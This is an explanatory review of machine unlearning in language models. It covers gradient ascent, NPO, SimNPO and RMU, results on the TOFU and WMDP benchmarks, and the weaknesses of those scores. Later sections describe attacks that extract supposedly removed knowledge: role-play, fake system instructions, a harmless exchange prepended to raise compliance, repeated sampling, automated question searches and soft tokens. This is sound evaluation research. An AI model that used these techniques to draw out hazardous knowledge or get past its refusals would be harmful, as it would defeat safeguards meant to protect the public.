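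In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, the training order affected whether unlearning one phrasing of an answer also suppressed another. The researchers taught the model two phrasings of each unsafe answer, along with a refusal, in six orders, and then made it unlearn one phrasing. The other phrasing also became unlikely in two of the orders but survived in the other four. A developer who tested the method on one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

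The proof covers only gradient ascent on linear regression. The extension to language models rests on the experiments, which measured how far apart the versions moved, not how far each was from a retrained model. Yu and colleagues also exclude from their result methods that use retained data, change how training is done, or come with certificates that rely on more access. Sharded training and Koloskova and colleagues' method therefore remain possible, but using the retain set takes a lot of computation when it contains trillions of words.

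### Removing examples is not removing a subject

All of these guarantees concern particular records. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest calling the removal of such records "untraining", and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour from a few examples of it. In their example, a developer removes two circles and a star from a training set of shapes. A model retrained on the rest still recognises the missing circles because it has seen plenty of others, but it no longer recognises the star because the data contained few stars.

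A model retrained without the forget set may still answer questions about it. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time with a certain document in its training data and 90% of the time without it, perfect removal of the document should leave a score of 90%. If the document made no difference, perfect removal should leave the model unchanged. Scoring below the retrained model would count as an error, even though a developer worried about weapons might prefer the lower score.

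For a whole subject, Triantafillou and colleagues instead propose comparing the unlearned model with one trained without any examples of the subject, even those missing from the forget set. They only sketch this comparison and give no method that provably achieves it. They also acknowledge that some general abilities have no natural set of examples to leave out.

The formal guarantees are therefore most useful for isolated facts, such as a street number that appears in a single record. They are less useful for knowledge of how a family of viruses spreads, which is closer to the case of the circles.

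### The five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. They argue for these with examples rather than theorems, although some of the mismatches follow almost directly from the definitions.

Suppressing an output is no substitute for removing training data. If a law requires a company to remove someone's records from a model, hiding them from users probably won't satisfy it, though it may be enough under other laws.

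Removing information from the training data does not guarantee that a model will never produce it, either. A model retrained without a certain phone number could still generate it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. A developer could remove more data, such as all comic books, spiders and red-and-blue clothing to be sure that an image generator never drew Spiderman, but this would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to.

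Barez and colleagues explain why this is especially hard for dangerous abilities. An ability draws on many pieces of knowledge, so a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild some of it from basic programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about school chemistry, which can be used to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules. Deleting all of school chemistry to prevent this would be absurd. How often a model would make these connections depends on how well it reasons, and has to be tested empirically.

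The next mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. If a hospital deletes a patient's records and retrains its model from scratch, the new model contains nothing learned from those records. But a user who types in the patient's age, address and other public details may still get a good guess at their illness, because the model has learned from similar patients.

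The tiger example from Shumailov and colleagues, in which a prompt restores a concept the model had lost, shows the same mismatch. The argument rests on an idealised example, but where it applies, the formal guarantee does not help. An unlearned model that is indistinguishable from a retrained one will learn the concept from the prompt just as easily.

Exact unlearning does not guarantee that a model cannot use a concept after someone explains it. Shumailov and colleagues expect the filters they recommend to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

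Whether an output causes harm also depends on what people do with it. An explanation of a single chemical reaction is harmless in almost everyone's hands, but it could be the missing step for someone who already has the rest of a recipe. No change to the weights can distinguish between these readers, though unlearning could make the explanation unavailable to all of them.

That would be an example of the last mismatch, unintended consequences. Removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about others, often unpredictably. Barez and colleagues warn that removing dual-use knowledge could seriously harm its beneficial uses, and even a perfectly precise method would not avoid this.

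Barez and colleagues also argue that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures. A model that no longer understands a type of security hole may miss it in code it writes or checks. More generally, a model may need to know what dangerous content looks like to avoid it. They also suggest that repeated unlearning and retraining could make a model harder to change later, and that combining several safety techniques could degrade it more than expected. These two suggestions are more speculative than the point about security holes.

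A company can partly avoid the conflict by keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate filter that checks the model's answers before users see them. Bogen and colleagues point out that the system as a whole still contains the knowledge, since a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him. That may be an acceptable compromise for a company that runs both the model and the filter on its own machines. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because users can leave the filter out. Publishing the filter with the model would also give them another program that contains some of the knowledge.

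## The standard methods and their benchmark results

No existing proof gives a useful guarantee for a large language model, so researchers mostly fine-tune the model and judge the result by test scores. The best-known methods share a structure, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\right].$$

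Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the text that follows it in the data. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the forget set $D_f$ or the retain set $D_r$. The forget loss $\ell_f$ shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set, the retain loss $\ell_r$ shrinks as the model gets better at the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after $x$. The methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

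### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

One standard method trains the model to be less and less likely to produce the forget-set text. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) tested this on chosen passages and found it effective, with little or no loss of general ability in larger models. It worked better on a few passages at a time than on all of them at once, and the results depended heavily on the kind of text.

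Gradient ascent is meant to make a model unlearn a text by reversing the weight changes that taught it the text. But the rest of training has changed the same weights, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent moves them along a new path instead of retracing the old one, leaving the model's internal representations largely intact.

A more immediate problem is that this loss has no lower limit. Halving the probability of a sentence lowers the loss by 0.69, whether that probability was 50% or one in a million. The method therefore keeps changing the weights to suppress facts that the model can no longer produce, which damages the model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate,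 however much the model has already forgotten.

Zhang and colleagues' language model behaved much the same way. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of a small set of facts, the result was best after six updates and then quickly got worse. When they tried to remove a larger share, the model ended up writing gibberish. Adding the retain loss, a combination called gradient difference, did not prevent the decline. Stopping early helps, but the best time to stop varied from case to case, and they found no pattern.

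### NPO and SimNPO

Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss that eases off once an answer has become unlikely. They started from direct preference optimization, a method for training a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. A forget set supplies only bad answers, so they dropped the half of the formula that deals with good ones. The result is negative preference optimization, or NPO:

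$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive number the developer chooses. The ratio starts at 1. As the model becomes less likely to give the answer, the ratio and the loss both shrink towards zero, and the loss cannot go below zero.

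For each answer, NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, $w$ starts at 1, which is plain gradient ascent. By the time the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $w$ is about 0.02 and the method has almost stopped lowering it. If $\beta$ is close to zero, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Under NPO, the simple classifier's weights drifted only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The smaller updates probably also make removal weaker, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO did.

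Fan and colleagues traced a remaining fault to the reference model. NPO measures progress by how far an answer has fallen from its starting probability, so it goes on pushing down an answer the model barely knew while one it had memorised still needs work. Every ratio also starts at 1, so in the early steps NPO behaves like gradient ascent and can do much of the same damage. Their version, SimNPO, drops the reference model and takes account of the answer's length instead:

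$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. $\gamma$ is an optional margin that makes the forgetting target stricter, and Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero. With $\gamma = 0$, the loss equals $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta})$, where $\bar{p} = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the typical probability of a token in the answer. SimNPO therefore pushes less once the typical token has become unlikely, whatever its probability was at the start. It also pushes less on long answers, which seem to be easier to remove.

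### RMU

Li and colleagues designed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which came out a month before NPO, to degrade a model's grasp of a whole subject using a sample of papers. The losses above lower the probability of particular wording, which suits a list of known answers, but nobody can write out every sentence that would help someone build a weapon. RMU therefore works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates for each token.

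$$\ell_f = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2 \qquad\quad \ell_r = \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in one chosen layer of the model being changed, and $h_0(t)$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the forget-set and retain-set texts. $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector, chosen once and then kept fixed, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The notation $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ means squared distance. Li and colleagues average each loss over its dataset, multiply the second by $\alpha$, and add the two. Their $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$.

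As training goes on, every token of a virology paper comes to produce nearly the same large, meaningless activation, while the activations for ordinary text stay the same as before. Li and colleagues found that later layers then process the virology poorly. They needed to change only three layers, which saves memory.

The biology forget set consisted of papers from the PubMed database, and the cybersecurity forget set consisted of selected passages from GitHub. The retain set was general Wikipedia text. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and security texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because otherwise the model relearned what it was supposed to forget. This choice matters for the results because nothing in the retain set protected the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

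*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later version of the target whose length is proportional to the activation's original length rather than fixed at $c$. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random push is chosen without regard to which features it disturbs, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap inside the model. The original version is still often used for comparison, as in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

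### TOFU and its invented authors

Retraining a language model to serve as a comparison is usually too expensive. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using made-up facts. Its benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 200 invented authors and 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). The comparison model is another copy of the starting model, fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which costs little to make. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

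The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the two models. For each question about a forgotten author, the program calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded correct one. A ratio near 1 means these probabilities are nearly the same. The test then finds the widest gap between the distributions of ratios in the unlearned model and the comparison model. A p-value of 1 means the test found no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

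This rule is lenient because a test can miss a difference when it has too little data. By the usual approximation, two sets of 40 ratios can differ by as much as 30 percentage points at their widest gap before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 400 ratios, the limit is about 10 points. The 1% task has only 40 questions, so a high score there means less than the same score on the 10% task.

TOFU also has a model utility score, which combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, covering the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Fan and colleagues reported these results for Llama 2 7B after removing 10 authors. The last column shows how closely the wording of the model's answers matched the correct answers for authors it was meant to retain.

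| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on remembered authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Never saw the 10 authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | under 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | under 0.00001 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The forget-quality column supports the reasoning behind NPO and SimNPO. NPO also did worse on the shorter half of the forgotten answers (0.58) than on the longer half (0.81), as Fan and colleagues' criticism predicts. SimNPO's model utility of 0.58 is close to the original 0.62, but the overlap between its answers about the authors it was supposed to remember and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.54. Model utility partly hides this loss because six of the nine numbers behind it concern real authors and world facts, which mostly held steady.

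Forget quality does detect some crude forms of suppression. Fan and colleagues also trained the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors, and its forget quality was below 0.00001. The score was so low because a model that was never trained on an author tends to invent a plausible answer instead. Zhang and colleagues found that this training also made the model say it didn't know the answers to commonsense questions.

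Scores on TOFU have risen considerably. In January 2024, Maini and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they tested forgot effectively. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried a few months later, only NPO with a retain loss scored above 0.05 on the 10% task while largely preserving model utility. With careful tuning, it did so even when they removed 90% of the authors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a newer related method that also rewards plausible wrong answers. Several of these scored above 0.91 on Llama 3.2 3B. Two methods that work through the prompt without changing the weights fell to nearly zero as the number of forgotten authors grew, although they had looked much better on the measures usually used for such methods.

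TOFU is an easy case, however. The model learned the facts recently, from a known set of 4,000 examples, and none of its other knowledge depends on where a fictional novelist was born. Dangerous biology is harder to remove because it is closely connected to ordinary biology.

### WMDP and the 2024 result

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is closer to the real problem. Li and colleagues, mainly from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and several universities, spent more than $200,000 on it. The published version has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), down from 4,157 in the first release. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%.

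A public exam on building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or is one component of it. Experts wrote the questions from scenarios of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Lawyers then reviewed the full set against US export controls. To test whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. One model scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU.

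The 2024 results were impressive. Each entry in the table gives the score before and after unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench scores how well a model holds a conversation. LLMU is an older method that combines gradient ascent with other losses.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 63.7% → 59.5% | 44.0% → 39.5% | 58.1% → 44.7% | 7.33 → 1.00 |
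| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, Zephyr's 63.7% in biology would mean that it knew about 52% of the answers, and its 31.2% after unlearning would mean that it knew about 8%. Its MMLU score fell by just one point. LLMU removed far less knowledge while damaging the model far more. The resulting model could still answer many MMLU questions but could hardly hold a conversation.

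RMU's one-point drop on MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, though. Accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the target. Someone studying for a virology exam would have found the model much less useful. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, and did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

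They also wondered whether RMU had obscured the knowledge more than removed it, since it changed only three layers. WMDP cannot settle that, because its scoring program only compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's answer. In principle, a method could bring the score down to 25% by disrupting the choice of letter on biology questions, while the model could still explain the answer in a paragraph. The 122 private questions don't rule this out, because Li and colleagues scored them the same way. Even so, they took a low score to mean that the model probably lacks what an attacker needs.

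### When the model is simply worse

A model that has lost its general abilities will also fail WMDP, so researchers report MMLU alongside it. But LLMU's conversation score shows that a model can keep its multiple-choice accuracy despite damage that any user would notice at once. General damage can also look like forgetting on TOFU. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) found that several methods' answers about forgotten authors shared few words with the correct ones mostly because the answers were nonsense, whereas a retrained model would have written fluent sentences with the wrong facts.

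Results from October 2026 show how hard the two kinds of loss are to separate. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, set out to protect harmless work in the same field. The method starts from pairs of requests, one hazardous and one harmless, that use much the same vocabulary. It runs the harmless ones through the model, records the activations $h$ that enter a given table of weights $W$, and finds the main directions in which they lie. If the columns of $V$ are those directions and $I$ is the identity matrix, then $P = I - VV^{\top}$ strips them out of any activation. The method only allows changes to the weights of the form $\Delta W P$, so the layer's output becomes

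$$Wh + \Delta W P h.$$

An activation that lies entirely within the protected directions has $Ph = 0$, so the change has no effect on it. In one version, Ronchetti runs gradient ascent within these limits on text about cyberattacks, using a loss with a floor to prevent collapse. A second version calculates the change in one step, without training.

Ronchetti tried both on four open models of 3 to 4 billion weights. With the gradient version at its standard setting, IBM's Granite-4.2-3B fell from 38.4% to 28.1% on WMDP's cyber questions, which is close to chance, but also from 52.4% to 32.3% on MMLU. Counting only points above the 25% expected from guessing, the model lost about 77% of its WMDP score and 73% of its MMLU score, so the method was hardly selective. In every setting where the WMDP score dropped substantially, MMLU dropped too. Protecting more directions preserved general knowledge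 but also left more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

RMU's 2024 scores look much better by this measure, since Zephyr lost 83% of its above-chance cyber score and only 3% of its above-chance MMLU score. The comparison is rough because the models and training data differ, but it does mean that the 2026 results are no advance over RMU on WMDP itself. They add a second measurement of how often the model agrees to help.

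### Refusing while still knowing

Ronchetti tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B on 519 open-ended hazardous requests held out from training. The model complied with 93 of them (17.92%) before unlearning and 8 (1.54%) after the gradient version of the method, a 91.4% reduction. It still complied with all the matching harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell by only about a point. Judged by the model's answers, the unlearning looked successful.

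The model became far less likely to help, but it kept nearly all the knowledge that WMDP's cyber questions test. Its accuracy on them fell from 49.32% to 48.01%, which is 26 fewer correct answers out of 1,987. Assuming the model guessed whenever it didn't have the answer, the share of questions it could answer without guessing fell from about 32% to about 31%.

The size of the effect on compliance is less certain than the 91.4% suggests. In another comparison in the same paper, at the same setting, Qwen's rate fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the rate for Google's Gemma-3-4B fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. But Ronchetti reaches the same conclusion, that the method steers the model towards refusing instead of erasing the facts.

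The results for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B support this reading. Unlike Qwen, it hardly ever refused before training, complying with 98.8% of the hazardous requests. After the same training as Qwen, it still complied with more than 99%. The training penalized technical text about cyberattacks and included no examples of refusals. Ronchetti suggests that making such text less likely leaves refusal as the next most probable reply in a model that, unlike SmolLM3, is already inclined to refuse.

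Neither measurement alone would have revealed this. The compliance test records whether a model refuses, not whether its answers are right, so a model that had lost the knowledge but gave wrong instructions would do badly on it. WMDP measures something closer to knowledge, but a model can score well on it and still refuse every direct request.

The difference matters for misuse of Qwen because, as Ronchetti points out, an attacker who has already narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask the model to choose between them. Refusal was also fragile. Placing one harmless question and answer before each hazardous request raised the unlearned model's compliance from 1.54% to 15.80%. Fine-tuning it on related passages for 100 steps did not raise its WMDP score, but unlearning had barely lowered that score, so there was little to recover.

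## Tests that question an unlearned model in new ways

Asking each question once, in one form, can miss knowledge that a slightly different approach would bring out, as the effect of one harmless exchange on Ronchetti's Qwen model suggests. Researchers try to find this knowledge by rewording the questions, translating them, asking for a fact indirectly, or collecting many answers to the same question. These tests don't change the model's weights. Most need only the access an ordinary customer has, so a leak matters even if the developer never releases the weights.

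### Forty questions asked in eight ways

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, attacked some of the models that had done well on TOFU. They had compared six methods on Llama 3.2 3B, but they dropped the two that work through the prompt because those had already failed the standard test. They used each of the other four to remove two of TOFU's invented authors, then targeted the 40 questions about those two in their attacks.

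A second model rewrote each question in eight ways: role-play, appeals to authority, fake system instructions, direct questions, hypothetical scenarios, multiple choice, step-by-step analysis and passages to complete. It then revised the attempts that failed. With four methods, this gave 1,280 responses. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

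| Method | Forget quality | Success, all eight groups | Direct | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

The success rate for the "unprotected base model" was 87.5%, so unlearning appeared to have barely helped. RMU did worst, but it also had the lowest forget quality. The three methods with forget quality above 0.91 leaked in 72.8% to 75.3% of cases.

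The results for direct questions are the strangest, because these attacks added little to TOFU's own wording and still succeeded about 80% of the time. Either the models would have answered many of the original questions too, or the scoring was too generous. Forget quality can't rule out the first explanation, because it compares probabilities and doesn't check the models' written answers. Scoring answers to the original English questions the same way would have helped settle this, but Gupta and colleagues don't report that score.

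The automatic scoring passed some wrong answers. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one of the other three, the SimNPO model made up an architect and a journalist as an author's parents, who are a florist and a game developer in TOFU. That answer scored 0.739, so a somewhat higher threshold would not have excluded it. Another wrong answer just passed at 0.213, and a correct one just failed at 0.190. The researchers chose the ten responses to cover a range of cases, so three in ten is not an estimate of the error rate.

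The audit raises particular doubts about RMU. All three RMU responses in the audit scored between 0.189 and 0.214, and two counted as leaks. One of those two gave a wrong answer. The other made general remarks about how an author's identity had shaped his work, but the question had already stated that identity. If many RMU responses scored this close to the threshold for a leak, the 84.3% figure depends heavily on the threshold the researchers chose.

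Gupta and colleagues also found that the scores correlated strongly (0.924) with a measure of shared wording. This is weaker support than it seems, because TOFU's correct answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, and a wrong answer written the same way shares many words with the correct one. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) avoided using word overlap as a measure on TOFU for this reason in *Leak@k*.

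### The missing comparison

The biggest weakness in the study by Gupta and colleagues is that it reports no attack on a model that had never learned the facts. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the "leaks" were guesses. In their main example, the SimNPO model names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name.

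Luck can't plausibly explain some of the other answers. The AltPO model correctly credited the same author with a Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. Some of the knowledge clearly survived, but the success rates don't measure how much.

Even the 87.5% is hard to interpret, because the paper also uses "base" for Llama before it had learned about the invented authors. The figure presumably describes the model afterward, since otherwise a model that knew nothing about these authors would have "leaked" more often than the unlearned models.

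Plain questions in seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 out of 1,116 (2.95%). The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But a leak in this test meant a certain amount of shared wording, so the figure isn't comparable with the English ones. There is also no figure for the model before unlearning, and a small model that learned a fact in English might never have been able to give it in Hindi. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked, especially since Russian questions had drawn unlearned knowledge out of Eldan and Russinovich's model.

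The attacks also covered only one small model and two fictional people, so the same rates may not apply to a larger model's knowledge of virology.

### Asking the same question many times

Reisizadeh and colleagues did include a model that was never taught the material when they tested repeated sampling. Benchmarks usually have a model output the most probable token at every step, which gives the same answer each time. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a correct answer that is only the third most probable will sometimes appear. Once the model has produced the first token of that answer, the remaining tokens are often highly probable.

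Their measure, leak@$k$, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and $c$ out of $n$ sampled answers are right, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers contains no correct ones. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question. If two of the 200 are correct, leak@1 is 1%, leak@10 is about 10% and leak@128 is about 87%.

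They tested this on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, using a separate program to judge whether an answer implied the correct one. The table shows some of their results when the model could choose any token.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never taught the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
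| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |

With 128 tries, even the model that had never learned the facts "leaked" 62.2% of them. The model that had learned them leaked 88.6% before unlearning, which is 26.4 points more. After NPO, it leaked 74.5%. That is 84% of the original rate, almost the same proportion as in Gupta and colleagues' study, but only 12.3 points above the never-taught model. By this rough subtraction, NPO removed about half of what the model had gained from learning the facts, which is poor but much better than the raw rates suggest.

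One of Reisizadeh and colleagues' news examples is about a Polish bus route to Hel, whose operator changed its number from 666 to 669. A model retrained without the news articles also produced 669 in one of 64 answers. If this counted as a leak, even retraining from scratch would have failed.

Four of the seven methods scored below the never-taught model at 128 answers. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, scored lowest, at 4.1%. It repeatedly samples answers during training and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. A score so far below the never-taught model's may reflect very thorough suppression.

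Leakage also depends on sampling settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to its few most probable tokens, leakage barely rose, even with 128 answers. A company can impose that restriction on its own service, but not on someone who has the model's weights.

An attacker would also have to recognise the right answer. The researchers already know it, so they can pick it out of 128 attempts. Someone looking for a stranger's address would see a list of candidates, which might be useful if one came up unusually often or if they could check each one. There might be no safe or cheap way to check a laboratory method.

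### Searching for a question that works

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for questions that reveal unlearned knowledge. A second model writes up to 1,500 versions of a question, and the program puts them to the unlearned model and scores the answers. The second model then revises the 20 highest-scoring versions, and the search continues for up to five rounds, or 4,220 versions in total, stopping as soon as one succeeds. An earlier automated search by Yuan, Jin and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge for 55.2% of questions.

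When asked the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% task plainly, a small Llama model gave the forgotten answer at most 4.75% of the time. The search raised this to between 8.25% for gradient difference and 60% for SimNPO. Rybak and colleagues put 100 WMDP biology questions to versions of Llama 3 8B. The models scored 21% to 32% on plain questions, close to guessing, and 31% to 93% with the search.

The marking on TOFU was much stricter than Gupta and colleagues' and counted doubtful cases as failures to extract the answer. The SimNPO model revealed the answer to only 2% of plain questions, whereas Gupta and colleagues' direct questions succeeded 80% of the time. The models and forget sets differ, but the marking probably explains much of that gap.

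Rewritten questions can reveal the answer, and strict marking doesn't fix this. The model that rewrites them is given the hidden answer and told not to reveal it, but sometimes does. In one example, the correct answer says that an author grew up in Karachi. The unlearned model named Karachi in reply to the plain question, but the marking missed it. The rewritten questions then included Karachi, and the search eventually counted a more detailed reply as a success. The first reply was better evidence of remaining knowledge because the question hadn't mentioned Karachi.

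The WMDP results are even harder to interpret. The search succeeds if any version of a question makes the correct letter the most probable of the four. A model that guessed at random each time would have a 94% chance of getting at least one of ten versions right. Real models do not guess independently each time, and the searches against gradient difference and SimNPO reached only 31% and 33%. But the rewriting model was also given the correct option, and in one of the paper's examples it replaced the question with one about a different biological effect. The 93% therefore shows how easily someone who knows the right option can steer the model towards it, rather than how much biology knowledge the search recovered.

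Rybak and colleagues did not run their search on a never-taught model either.

The results show that how methods rank on one test does not reliably predict how they rank on another. NPO and SimNPO had nearly equal scores on plain WMDP questions, but the search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU the order reversed, with 36.25% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO.

### Reaching a fact indirectly

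The August 2026 benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests whether a model can still use a fact that it no longer states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) had warned that seemingly forgotten facts may persist through related information. The benchmark uses chains of facts and changes of name, but it also asks the model to apply a general rule, find what two things have in common, eliminate alternatives, or reason backwards from something that did not happen. It tests six unlearning methods on three models of 8 to 32 billion weights, using facts from the real world and from the Harry Potter books.

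Some methods mainly reduced accuracy on direct questions. PALU, which interferes with the model's predictions at the point where a sensitive answer would begin, cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on direct questions by 80.4% but did not reduce its accuracy on backward-reasoning questions. Gradient ascent cut the same model's accuracy by 29.3% on direct questions and only 7.4% on questions about eliminating alternatives.

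But a model can sometimes answer these questions correctly without the forgotten fact. In one example, every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and a certain person does not. Anyone can conclude that this person is not Dumbledore's student without having heard of Harry Potter. Even a proper chain of reasoning can end in a fact that is easier to guess than the one it started from. A model that has forgotten that Louis Joseph was French may still guess that he was a citizen of a European country. So the uneven results could partly reflect how easy each kind of question is to answer without the missing knowledge.

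The benchmark also tests repeated sampling. For each question that a model seemed to have forgotten, the researchers drew five answers and counted the fact as recovered if at least one was right. The recovery rate ranged from 4% to 96% for direct questions and from about 6% to 91% for multi-step ones. Multi-step questions had the higher rate in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method, although guessable answers may again account for some of this. The 4% came from using PALU on Llama 3.1 8B, but that model also lost half of its score on a general reasoning test. On Qwen3-14B, PALU's rate was 51.8%.

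### What success and failure prove

A successful attack proves that knowledge remains in the model only if neither the question nor chance could have supplied the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed how badly an attack can fail this condition in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that a program feeds into a model in place of words and adjusts until the model gives a chosen answer. The program needs access to the model's weights but does not change them.

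Chen and colleagues extracted TOFU's answers from every unlearned version of Llama 2 they tried, using an average of 3.06 to 3.40 soft tokens. But a copy that had never learned the facts needed an average of only 3.07. A single soft token could even make a model output 150 random characters it had not memorised. The soft tokens themselves supplied the answers, so the test would have given a positive result for any model, whether or not it knew the facts.

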